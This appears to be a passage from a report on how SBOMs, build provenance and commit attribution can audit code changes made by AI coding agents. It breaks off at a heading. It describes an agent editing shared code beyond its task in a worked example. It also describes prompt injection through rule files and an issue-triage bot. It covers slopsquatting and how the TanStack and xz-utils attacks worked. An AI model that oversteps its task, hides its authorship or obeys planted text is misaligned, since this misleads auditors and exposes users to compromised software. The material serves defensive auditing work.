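The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU, and mostly excludes open-source software that its makers don't earn money from. Annex I, reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, requires manufacturers to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies". Most of the Act, including the SBOM duty, applies from 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. A duty to report vulnerabilities and incidents within 24 hours has applied since 11 September 2026.

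*SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) adds that authorities can demand the SBOM if they give reasons, but manufacturers don't have to publish it. It also notes that a company can hardly report an exploited flaw within a day if it doesn't know which of its products contain the flawed component, so the reporting duty already creates a practical need for SBOMs.

If the SBOMs listed only top-level dependencies, which is the legal minimum, they would include `pagekit` for `portal` and `templater` for `kiosk`, and the query for `yamlread` would return neither product.

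In the United States, federal agencies may ask their suppliers for an SBOM but are not required to. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued on 23 January 2026, withdrew the earlier government-wide rules on software security, calling them "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software. They can require by contract that a supplier provide a current SBOM on request and, for cloud services, one that describes the running system. The minimum elements that CISA published in July 2026 create no new requirement either.

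### What an agent's new dependency looks like

Suppose somebody asks a coding agent to let users of `portal` download their data as a spreadsheet, and the agent adds a package called `sheetwriter`. If an SBOM is generated before and after the change, the second one has a new node for `sheetwriter`, a new edge to it from `portal`, and perhaps a dozen more nodes for the packages `sheetwriter` needs. A reviewer can read that difference in a minute, but a lockfile diff with the same information may run to hundreds of lines.

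None of CISA's 17 fields records why somebody added a component or who asked for it. The "SBOM Author" field names whoever generated the list, who may have had no part in choosing the component. An agent could write its reason in a CycloneDX free-text annotation, but that would be another claim by the agent.

Current practice therefore predicts that SBOMs will show which declared components an agent added, if they are generated from a good lockfile or build. They won't show why the agent added them or cover the code it wrote itself. The evidence on agents so far supports this. It also suggests that the missing reasons matter, because agents seem to check very little before installing a component.

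### Whether agents check before they install

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials. In each, an AI coding assistant received a copy of a research software project and had to install it. Shan deposited a full plan of the study beforehand so that nobody could adjust the hypotheses or analysis to fit the results.

Shan made nine copies of each of six projects. One copy was unmodified. Four copies each added one thing a careful installer could consult: an SBOM, a signature on the release, a signed record of the build, or a file naming the project's official channels. Another had all four. Two had a signature or a build record from the wrong issuer, as a forged release would. The last reproduced contradictions from the projects' real metadata. Shan then scored the assistants from logs of the files they opened and the commands they ran, ignoring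 what they said they had done.

The assistant opened one of these files before installing, or without installing at all, in nine of the 1,920 trials (0.5%). Only one of the nine involved a copy with only an SBOM added. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or a build record in any trial, so a forged one worked as well as a real one. The unmodified copies had nothing to open, and the difference between them and the copies with something added was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.50).

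The 0.5% depends heavily on which models took part. A small open model running on consumer hardware accounted for 1,200 of the trials, and it typically finished in two steps and never opened the files. All nine cases came from Claude Sonnet 5's 360 trials, a rate of 2.5%. In a smaller supplement with three stronger models, one of 194 trials counted as a check. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive model at about a dollar per trial, opened no files in its 50 trials.

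Requiring the assistant to request permission for every command didn't help. It opened a file in three of the 960 trials with this requirement and in six of the 960 without it. But a script granted every request automatically, so the study didn't test what a person reading the requests would have caught.

The installations were also somewhat artificial. The software was already on the machine, which had no network connection, and most installation commands failed because they couldn't download further packages. Shan used one fixed prompt for each way of running the assistants, and an assistant explicitly told to verify signatures might well do so. Still, the result shows that publishing an SBOM is not enough to make an agent read it. Shan concludes that the check belongs in the program that runs the model, where it would happen at every installation. Until then, if `sheetwriter` appears in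 the SBOM, an auditor shouldn't assume that the agent checked where it came from.

### Invented names and vulnerable versions

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register such a name and publish malicious code under it, a technique called slopsquatting. Anyone can publish on PyPI or npm, the main JavaScript registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

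In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the most recent large measurement, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked every package they mentioned against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model answered. An earlier study put the same questions to models from 2023 and 2024 and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in the newer group did about as well as the others, but commercial models have hardly improved. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those names could reach users of all five.

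These models came out between October 2025 and March 2026, and newer ones may do better. They also had only one attempt at each question, whereas an agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message and can look for the right one. An invented name therefore does little harm until somebody registers it. That seems to be rare, as only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. However, at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it, and somebody published malware under another name after the models had suggested it.

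Checking that a package exists is not a sufficient defence. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models of the kind people run on their own computers, and found that half of the wrong names they produced already existed on PyPI as low-quality placeholders or lookalikes. Churilov would not have counted these names, because they matched existing packages.

If an agent installs such a package, the SBOM lists it like any other component, with a name, a version and a hash. A query for known vulnerabilities won't flag it until somebody reports the malware. An auditor does better to compare the SBOM with the last approved one and look up the age and publisher of any new component, as Trent suggests.

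An SBOM is much more useful when an agent picks a real package in a version with a known flaw. Agents appear to be bad at noticing such versions. Shan cites a July 2026 study in which Bagmar and Saraf tried 12 install-time attacks on seven models and four of the programs that run them. No combination of model and program detected a vulnerable version. But the SBOM lists the version number, so the query that found `yamlread` 1.4 would find this package too, regardless of who chose it or why.

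### Code that never becomes a component

Now suppose the agent had written its own settings-file reader in `util` instead of adding a library. Because its training data included the source code of `yamlread` 1.4, it reproduced the flawed function almost line for line. `portal` then has the flaw, but its SBOM has no `yamlread` entry that would lead the query to return it.

The SBOM lists everything that a generator could have read. Generators look for declared packages and for traces that installed packages leave, and this function has neither. It is a few dozen lines in one of the product's own files, without a name, version or package URL. Comparing hashes wouldn't help, because the copy isn't exact. Trent argues that even tools that search for known code often miss such copies, since an agent tends to rewrite what it borrows. He gives no figures for how often agents reproduce vulnerable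 code this way, so the size of the problem is unclear.

CISA's guidance treats copied code as effectively a dependency, which the SBOM's author may list as if it were the project's own modified version of the original package. A developer who pasted a function from a website can follow this advice because they know where the function came from. But a model usually gives no indication when it reproduces code from its training data, and the session log would show the agent writing a new function.

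An agent that writes code where a person would have installed a library makes the SBOM shorter. The company then has fewer security announcements to follow, which is usually considered good, but it also loses the entry that would have alerted it if the new code contains an old flaw.

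## Signed records of how software was built

Suppose the company releases `portal` 2.2 a week after the agent rewrote the timestamp function in `core`, and an auditor wants to know whether customers now have the new function. The SBOM lists external packages but not the commit that the product was built from, so it can't settle this. The auditor needs provenance, which is a record of an artefact's inputs, the process that made it and who was responsible.

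### Entities, activities and agents

A common vocabulary for provenance comes from W3C, the body that sets standards for the web. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define three types of node:

- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a commit or an idea.
- An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

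People, organisations and running software can all be agents in this sense, so a coding agent and the company that runs it would both count.

The relations have names in the past tense because provenance covers only what has already happened. Here is the build of `portal` 2.2 in slightly shortened PROV notation, where 9b07 is the commit that contains the agent's edit and `testkit` is a made-up testing tool:

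```
used(build-318, commit-9b07)
used(build-318, pagekit-5.2)
used(build-318, testkit-2.0)
wasGeneratedBy(portal-2.2, build-318)
wasDerivedFrom(portal-2.2, commit-9b07)
wasDerivedFrom(portal-2.2, pagekit-5.2)
wasAssociatedWith(build-318, build-service)
```

Each line is an edge from the first item in the brackets to the second. The `used`, `wasGeneratedBy` and `wasDerivedFrom` edges all point back in time, so an auditor who follows them from a product reaches its inputs.

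The build used `testkit`, but `portal` has no `wasDerivedFrom` edge to it. Moreau and Missier compare such cases to a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. A derivation also requires the input to have influenced the output, and whoever writes the PROV record decides whether it did. A machine can log `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` as events, but `wasDerivedFrom` may be somebody's judgement.

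Another relation, `actedOnBehalfOf`, records delegation. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She traces the chart back through two processing steps to a government dataset, and also to Derek, who made the chart on behalf of a company. The same relation could connect a coding agent to whoever gave it a task. But anyone can write a PROV record, and these relations don't prevent false ones.

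### Signing each step

A digital signature makes a record harder to fake. The signer computes the signature from the record and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact record.

However, signing the parts of a product is not enough to protect the whole. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) cites an attack on the operating system Linux Mint. Every package in its disk image had a signature, but attackers broke into the project's web server and redirected downloads to a modified image.

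The in-toto system covers the whole chain of steps. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, who may perform each one and which files it may change. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing the hashes of its input and output files, along with by-products such as the exit code. Before installing the product, the user's software checks that the layout has the owner's signature and hasn't expired. It then checks that authorized parties signed the record for each step, and that the files leaving one step are the same ones that entered the next.

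Torres-Arias and colleagues analysed three deployments and concluded that these deployments could address between 83% and 100% of past attacks of this kind, assuming the attacker doesn't have the project owner's private key.

One of their examples is a rule that a translation step must not alter source code. A company could restrict a coding agent in the same way. The agent's task was to speed up the monthly report, so a rule limiting its changes to `report` would have rejected the edit to `core`. The rule would also have rejected a correct edit to `core`.

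### One attestation and its checks

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact identified by its cryptographic hash. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends building one in layers, with an envelope on the outside that holds the signature. The envelope contains an in-toto statement, which attaches a set of facts (the predicate) to one or more artefacts (the subject). The predicate can be, for example, build provenance or an SBOM.

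For `portal` 2.2 the statement might look like this, with the hashes shortened and plain names where the format has web addresses:

```
{"subject": [{"name": "portal-2.2.tar.gz",
              "digest": {"sha256": "c41f..."}}],
 "predicateType": "SLSA provenance",
 "predicate": {
   "buildDefinition": {
     "externalParameters": {"repository": "example/portal",
                            "branch": "main",
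                            "workflow": "release.yml"},
     "resolvedDependencies": [{"name": "example/portal",
                               "digest": {"gitCommit": "9b07..."}}]},
   "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "hosted-builder"}}}}
```

The subject is the released file. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* matches subjects by hash alone, so the attestation still applies if the file is renamed, but not if even one byte of it changes. The external parameters describe the request to the build platform, which was to run the release workflow (a file of build steps) from the main branch of this repository. `resolvedDependencies` identifies the source revision by its commit hash. The last line identifies the builder.

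Many open-source projects sign through Sigstore, a public service, so they don't have to guard a long-lived key. The build platform gives each running job a temporary credential that identifies its repository and workflow. Sigstore checks the credential and issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that identity. Anyone who obtains the credential while it is valid can therefore sign as the project.

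A consumer who downloads `portal` 2.2 runs three checks:

1. Compute the hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the subject.
2. Verify the signature, and confirm that it belongs to a builder the consumer trusts.
3. Compare the repository, branch and workflow with the expected ones.

The expected values have to come from somewhere else. The producer can publish them, or the consumer can take them from the first release and investigate if a later one differs. Someone who skips the third check and only confirms that a valid attestation exists would accept a package that an attacker had properly built from a different repository.

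If all three checks pass, the auditor can look up commit 9b07, find the agent's edit and conclude that customers who run version 2.2 have the new function.

### What the build levels guarantee

How far to believe the attestation depends on how hard it would have been to produce a false one. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a specification from an industry group within the Open Source Security Foundation. Version 1.2 of SLSA grades builds from 0 to 3:

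| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Provenance exists, possibly without a signature | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance itself | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build steps | Tampering during the build |

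At Level 2 a consumer still has to trust every developer who can influence the build steps. If a coding agent can edit the release workflow, the consumer has to trust the agent too. At Level 3 the consumer trusts the platform instead.

Even Level 3 has gaps. It requires only a best effort at listing dependencies, so `pagekit` might be missing from the provenance of `portal`. The level also applies to a single build, so `portal` could reach Level 3 while `pagekit` had no provenance at all. The platform also doesn't have to stop a producer from running a risky build. According to the specification, Level 3 only ensures that "a well-intentioned build runs securely".

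Because a consumer can't determine the level from the provenance alone, somebody has to assess the platform. The consumer then trusts that platform's signatures up to the level it reached.

### The Mini Shai-Hulud compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. One of them has 12.7 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in about six minutes, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The malicious versions contained software that steals credentials. They were part of a self-spreading campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, which reached 172 packages within 48 hours, according to VentureBeat.

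The attacker planted files in a cache that several of TanStack's build jobs shared. The project's release job later loaded those files, and the attacker's code ran inside it. The code took the job's temporary credential and used it to publish the malicious versions. According to NVD, the attacker never modified the release workflow.

All 84 versions had attestations with valid signatures. The statements in them were true, as SLSA acknowledged in its response, but each left something open:

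| Statement in the attestation | True? | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| The package has this hash | Yes | Whether the contents are safe |
| A GitHub-hosted machine ran the job | Yes | Whether an earlier job had influenced this one |
| The job belonged to TanStack's repository | Yes | Whether everything in the package came from there |
| The job ran the release workflow on the main branch | Yes | Whether the workflow succeeded, and whether it was the workflow that published the package |

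In PROV terms, the build had also `used` the planted files. The attestations looked just like those on legitimate packages, so they can't have contained an edge that revealed this. Someone who followed the provenance back to TanStack's repository and read the entire source revision would not have found the malware.

The job results did contain a clue, because both release jobs had failed after the tests caught a problem. The workflow never reached its own publishing step, but the attacker's code had already published the packages by then. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published from failed jobs would have caught this within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a job succeeded.

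### Whether Level 3 provenance failed

VentureBeat and Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, the security company that detected the attack, both reported that every malicious version had valid Level 3 provenance. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* has a section on why provenance failed to protect users. VentureBeat adds that a commercial scanner flagged all 84 versions within six minutes, while provenance checks flagged none. It concludes that provenance shows where a package was built but not whether anyone authorised the build.

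The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the build had never met Level 3. The provenance npm generates reaches Level 2. The platform broke three of the Level 3 isolation rules: one build could plant files in another's cache, an earlier build could influence a later one, and code inside a build could access the signing identity. A platform that followed those rules would have blocked this route of attack.

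SLSA is right that these packages weren't Level 3, because the specification forbids builds from contaminating each other's caches at that level. The attack shows how easily people misjudge a package's level, not that Level 3 fails. If a security company and the technology press took these packages for Level 3, an ordinary developer could hardly have done better.

SLSA also concedes much of the critics' other point. A check for the expected builder, repository and workflow would have passed. Once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted build, no rule applied to the finished attestation can undo the damage. Level 3 makes it much harder for an attacker to run code there, but it doesn't address whether the source is sound. If TanStack's maintainers had merged malicious code by mistake, a Level 3 platform would still have built it and signed an accurate attestation.

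Users still have to trust someone at Level 3. A GitHub project currently reaches that level by using a shared workflow instead of writing its own, so its users depend on whoever controls the shared workflow.

### Rebuilding instead of trusting the builder

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical file. Anyone with the source can then verify `portal` 2.2 by checking out commit 9b07, installing the same versions of the dependencies and tools, running the build on their own machine and comparing the hash with c41f. If the hashes match, they don't have to trust the company's build platform. In the TanStack case, a clean rebuild would have produced a different file from the malicious one.

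Many builds need changes before others can reproduce them. For example, a build that writes the current time into its output gives a new hash on every run. The approach can work on a large scale, as it does for the Go programming language. Most Go developers download packages through a central server, which they can trust because others can reproduce what it serves.

Most consumers would rather rely on other people's rebuilds than do their own, so it matters how independent those people are. Suppose each of three builders has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control. If the chances are independent, the probability that the attacker controls all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. If all three run the same build software and the attacker's only way in is a flaw in that software, the probability is 1%. SLSA warns about this case. It doesn't require reproducible builds at any level,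 partly because the owners of closed-source software would have to give outsiders their code.

A rebuild reproduces any faults in the source, so every rebuild of `portal` 2.2 would have the same time-zone error and accept the same expired logins.

Established practice suggests that, in audits of coding agents, build provenance will link a product to its source revision but won't certify that the source is harmless or that anyone intended it. The TanStack case is evidence of both limits. It also shows that the link is reliable only if the platform isolates its builds or somebody reproduces the result. The case didn't involve code written by a coding agent, so it is indirect evidence. But the checks on an attestation are the same whoever wrote the commit, and there is no obvious reason why they would reveal more about an agent's code than about a person's.

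### Why an agent's session usually can't be repeated

SLSA defines source as what people directly wrote or reviewed, and its provenance goes back no further than the source. Commit 9b07 meets this definition only if a person reviewed it, and most agent-written changes get no review. SLSA has separate rules on who may change source and how, but they don't cover how an author came to write the code.

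One way to extend the record is to treat the agent's session as another build step. Its inputs are the request, the model and the repository at commit 4e1d, and its output is commit 9b07. PROV can express this with the same relations as before. An auditor can check a build by running it again and comparing hashes, but this usually fails for an agent's session, for several reasons.

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, usually by randomly sampling each one from the probabilities it computes for all possible tokens. If a second run had a 99% chance of producing the same token as the first at every step, it would reproduce a twelve-line edit of 150 tokens with probability 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. For a session of 20,000 tokens, the probability would be practically zero, and even at 99.9% per token it would be about two in a billion. Two different sessions can still end in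 the same edit, but an auditor can't rely on that.

Even with sampling turned off, so that the model always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different output. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may change too.

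The context also changes. An agent reads files, web pages, error messages and command output, and some of these will be different a month later. The company behind the agent may also have changed its built-in instructions. A replay would need a stored copy of everything the model received, in the same order.

Finally, the model may no longer be available. Companies retire old models, and if a company never released a model's weights (the numbers that define it), nobody outside the company can run it.

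A company that needs repeatable sessions could get much closer to them by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It would have to keep the weights, the random seed, every input and the software, which would have to do its arithmetic in the same order every time. A matching replay would be good evidence that nobody had altered the code between the model's output and the commit, but not that the code was correct, since the replay would reproduce the time-zone error too.

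Without a replay, the auditor has to rely on a log kept during the session and trust whoever or whatever kept it. If the agent can edit its own log, that log is about as easy to forge as Level 1 provenance.

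## Who wrote the change, and what they meant by it

Build provenance traces `portal` 2.2 back only as far as commit 9b07. To find out who was responsible for the commit, an auditor has to use what Git and the code host recorded when the commit arrived. Those records are mostly based on the assumption that a change has a known human author who meant to make it.

### Names, signatures and sign-offs

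Suppose that a developer called Ines gave the agent its task, and that the agent committed its edit from her laptop. The commit might look like this:

```
author     Ines Roth <ines@example.com>
committer  Ines Roth <ines@example.com>

Speed up timestamp parsing for the monthly report

Signed-off-by: Ines Roth <ines@example.com>
```

In Git, the author is whoever wrote the change and the committer is whoever stored it in the repository. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that somebody else emailed. Git usually copies both names from a settings file and verifies neither, so Ines could commit under any name. An agent that runs Git commands on her laptop commits as Ines unless somebody has configured it differently.

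A commit can also have a digital signature. GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if the signature matches a key that the committer has registered, so an outsider can't get the label just by typing in Ines's name. But if her laptop signs commits automatically, it signs the agent's commits with her key too. The signature is then good evidence that the commit came from someone or something with access to the key, but it doesn't indicate whether Ines read it.

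The `Signed-off-by` line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which the Linux kernel project introduced in 2004 and many other projects have adopted. By adding the line, contributors certify that they wrote the contribution or have the right to submit it under the project's licence. This legal statement doesn't cover whether the code does what anyone wanted. Both people and agents can have Git add the line by including the `-s` option in the commit command.

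### Trusted people and trusted robots

SLSA's rules for source code rely less on what the committer enters, because the hosting platform has to record who did what. SLSA's *Source*, the part of version 1.2 that covers this, has four levels:

| Source level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its source in a version control system |
| 2 | The platform preserves the history and issues tamper-resistant records of who made each change and when |
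| 3 | The platform enforces the organisation's own rules on chosen branches, such as passing tests |
| 4 | Two trusted persons agree to every change on protected branches |

From Level 2 on, a false name in the author field matters less, since the platform also records which account submitted the commit.

A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so a coding agent can't be one. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts. Its "identity and codebase cannot be unilaterally influenced", meaning that nobody can take over its account or alter its program alone. One example is Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's libraries. Organisations may let a trusted robot merge changes without review by two people.

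The definition doesn't mention coding agents, but a literal reading could include them, since a company can protect an agent's account and fix the versions of the model and of the program that runs it. However, while Dependabot's behavior follows almost entirely from its code, an agent's also depends on the text it reads, including prompts, files in the repository and tool output. Anyone who can write some of that text may be able to steer the agent without tampering with its identity or codebase.

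*Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* gives the example of rule files, where developers keep standing instructions for an assistant. An attacker who can plant text there may get the assistant to run commands, change configuration files or add a compromised dependency. If SLSA's condition is meant to prevent any single person from deciding what a robot does, an agent that reads text from outsiders doesn't meet it.

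Strike Graph's *AI Agent Hacks Another AI Agent Inside Google* (2026), a vendor's podcast page, describes a case in the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit. A bot there sorted incoming issues (bug reports and requests that anybody can submit) and posted comments with the status of a trusted collaborator. Dan Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, found that outsiders could use this bot to reach a second agent that hardly anyone could otherwise instruct.

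SLSA also warns that someone who controls both a robot account and a personal account can in effect approve their own change. It suggests barring robots from contributing and reviewing, or requiring more human reviews when they do.

In a Level 4 project without an exception for robots, the number of people who must approve an agent's edit depends on which account the agent uses. If it submits from its own account, two people must approve. If it submits from Ines's account, Ines counts as the uploader and only one other person must approve, even if Ines never read the code. A company that runs its agents under its developers' names can therefore reach Level 4 with less human review than one that labels them openly, which is presumably unintended.

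In *Proposal*, GitHub user razashariff suggests that SLSA add separate levels for AI agents, based on such things as who built the agent, whether its model and tools are the expected ones, and whether anyone has altered its permissions. Those checks would be useful, but the proposal's four listed risks don't include text that the agent reads while it works.

### The xz-utils backdoor

The assumption that a trusted person means well had failed before coding agents were common. For years, one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, looked after xz-utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In late 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next year, several accounts with no other known history complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. By 2023, Tan was publishing releases.

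In February and March 2024 Tan released two versions with a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, it let whoever held a particular private key run commands through the remote-login service. Tan had hidden the malicious code in two compressed files added as test data. A few extra build-script lines, included in the release archives but not in the Git repository, extracted it. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, investigated because logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He disclosed the backdoor on 29 March, before the major Linux distributions had put it in their stable releases.

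Tan would have passed every identity check described so far. Collin had given the account its permissions, and Tan signed the releases with a key that people had come to associate with that account. In SLSA's terms, Tan was a trusted person. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, but even a verified legal name would not have revealed the plan.

The commit history also contained a plausible but false explanation. In March, Tan replaced the two test files with new ones that contained an updated backdoor. Tan wrote in the commit message that the originals had depended on random data from one machine, and that the new files used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them.

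SLSA's rules would have helped in part. If a hosted platform had built the releases from the repository, the releases would not have contained the extra lines, and the backdoor would have stayed inactive. Level 4 would have required a second person to approve the test files, but a reviewer can learn little from compressed data, especially when one of the files is meant to be corrupt. The SLSA specification states that it doesn't address reviewers who are tricked or who approve without reading, or two trusted people who collude.

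Tan contributed to the project for more than two years before releasing the backdoor. If an agent already has commit access, an attacker may only need to put text where the agent will read it, though the agent may well ignore it.

### Ways to mark an agent's work

A trailer is a line at the end of a commit message with a keyword and a value, such as the `Signed-off-by` line above. Agents that disclose their involvement usually do so in a `Co-authored-by` trailer and leave their user as the main author, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Less often, the agent is the commit's author, and some agents add another trailer such as "Generated by: Claude". Capitalisation varies, so *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) ignored it when searching for such names, and found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories.

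The Linux kernel's documentation separates assistance from responsibility. Agents must not add a `Signed-off-by` line, because only a human can certify the DCO. The person who submits the change has to review the code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. An `Assisted-by` trailer identifies the agent and the model version, and can also list specialised analysis tools. For the `core` change, the two lines might be:

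```
Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:model-7
Signed-off-by: Ines Roth <ines@example.com>
```

*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of contribution guidelines, quotes one project that requires contributors to choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". The Terraform infrastructure project asks agents to identify themselves in the pull request title. The study could not establish how often contributors follow such rules.

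A trailer applies to the whole commit, though people often revise what an agent wrote. Line-level formats are more precise. Agent Trace, a format that the makers of the code editor Cursor published in 2026, assigns ranges of lines to a contributor, who can be human, AI, mixed or unknown. A shortened record for the twelve lines in `core` could look like this:

```
{"vcs": {"type": "git", "revision": "9b07..."},
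 "files": [{"path": "core/timestamps.py",
   "conversations": [{
     "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "example/model-7"},
     "ranges": [{"start_line": 40, "end_line": 51}]}]}]}
```

The record can also link to the conversation that produced the lines, and through it to the session log. A tool can use a hash of the lines to recognise them after they have moved.

git-ai, an open-source extension to Git, keeps similar information in Git notes, which are attachments to a commit that don't alter its hash. It tries to carry the information along when developers squash commits (merge several into one) or otherwise rewrite history. It doesn't guess which lines came from an AI, but relies on the agent's software to report them. If Ines pastes code from a chatbot in her browser, no agent reports it and git-ai has nothing to record.

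A project can also copy such marks into its signed build records. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* gives a script that collects the `Assisted-by` trailers from a range of commits and copies them into a custom field of the SLSA provenance. Once the provenance is signed, nobody can alter the list without invalidating the signature. But the field belongs to the external parameters, which SLSA treats as untrusted until the consumer has checked them. And if the agent added no trailer, the script writes an empty list, just as it does for code people wrote by hand.

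### How much of the work carries a mark

Nobody knows the exact share, because unmarked agent work looks like human work. Marking is optional and patchy. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code users can replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor users can turn the trailer off. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for crediting Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. They also cite *AgenTag* (2026), which found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests that a widely used dataset labelled as human.

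Horikawa and colleagues collected commits from 1,226 established open-source repositories. Between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6% of the commits they labelled as either human or agent had a recognised agent signature, which they treat as a lower bound. GitHub's figure for September 2026 is more than 40%, but it counts pull requests across the whole site, including new and private projects. Much of the difference may therefore have causes other than missing signatures.

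People also seem reluctant to credit an AI with writing code. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits from 2023 to 2025 and found that most developers acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few explicitly credited them with writing the code. Commits with explicit credit received only slightly more scrutiny, so fear of a bad reception can't fully justify this. In *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026), none of the 23,065 commits by students on a prototyping course listed an agent as co-author, although some students credited AI tools in prose. One of the three cohorts took the course in 2023, before today's coding agents existed, so part of that result is unsurprising.

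If marks are missing, an auditor could try to recognise an agent's work by its style. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by removing the signatures from known agent commits and training detectors to tell them from human ones. Given one random commit of each kind, the best detector would rank the agent's as more suspicious about 86% of the time. But agent commits were rare in the data, at about 590 in every 10,000. Reading the 100 most suspicious of 10,000 commits would find about 32 of the agents' commits and miss the other 558 or so. The remaining 68 would be labelled human, though a few may be agents' work that nobody marked, which the study couldn't check.

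The detectors also depended mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human message. A user can reduce this difference by asking for shorter messages. A detector trained without Claude Code's commits, and with a threshold tuned on other agents, caught 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

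Even a person who looks closely may not be able to tell whether AI wrote a change. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said he had used AI only for autocompletion. The commits had no agent signature, and the available evidence doesn't show who was right.

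An auditor therefore can't conclude from a missing authorship mark that a person wrote the code, just as a missing edge in an extracted code graph doesn't prove that no relationship exists.

### The request, the interpretation and the reasons

Knowing who wrote the `core` change would not tell us what it was for. People use "intent" to mean at least three things, and the answer for this change is different for each.

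The request is what Ines typed, "make the monthly report faster." It is easy to store word for word, but it doesn't specify whether the agent may edit code that other modules use, or whether timestamps must keep their time zones.

An interpretation is one way of settling such questions. Suppose the agent had asked, and Ines had replied that it could edit shared code as long as nothing else behaved differently. Her reply would be a decision with a known author, and an auditor could see that the edit violates it. Wang and colleagues propose an intent map for recording such choices. In the example, nobody asked and the agent settled the questions itself, so an accurate record would show that no person chose an interpretation.

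The reasons are the model's own explanations of its work, such as "the report only needs dates, so the time zone is unnecessary". This reason is true of the report but wrong for `auth`, which the agent never looked at.

Current tools mostly record the developer's request. For *Choose Your Own Adventure*, Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed eight developers, who said that assistants often misunderstood them and lost track of earlier instructions. One said the assistant had forgotten the first prompt by the third. Developers also struggled to tell the AI's edits from their own. Exarhakos and colleagues then built EvoGraph, an editor plugin that stores prompts and code changes in one graph and traces each change back to its prompt. Twenty participants tried it and felt that it helped them keep track of AI-generated changes, but these are impressions from two short programming tasks.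 The eight interviewees disagreed about whether reviewers would want such a history. One didn't care how the author had prompted the AI as long as the code worked and looked good.

A link to the prompt also doesn't show whether a person agreed with the result. In *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, a discussion in the compiler project LLVM about a bot that repairs build files, one participant argued that engineers should be able to defend a change in their own terms. They would accept "We need a new target because there is a new library" as a reason, but not "the AI told me so." They also suggested that the bot could explain each change in the commit message. A project that did both would have one reason from a person who answers for it and another from a model. A graph should give these reasons different types because they justify different amounts of trust.

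Established practice therefore predicts that an authorship edge can identify a model, a session and an approver if the agent's software or the hosting platform recorded them at the time. A stored explanation is a claim that needs its own evidence. The xz-utils commit message supports this point for human authors. For agents, there are measurements of whether they describe their changes correctly and whether they disclose how they reached a result.

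### Descriptions that don't match the code

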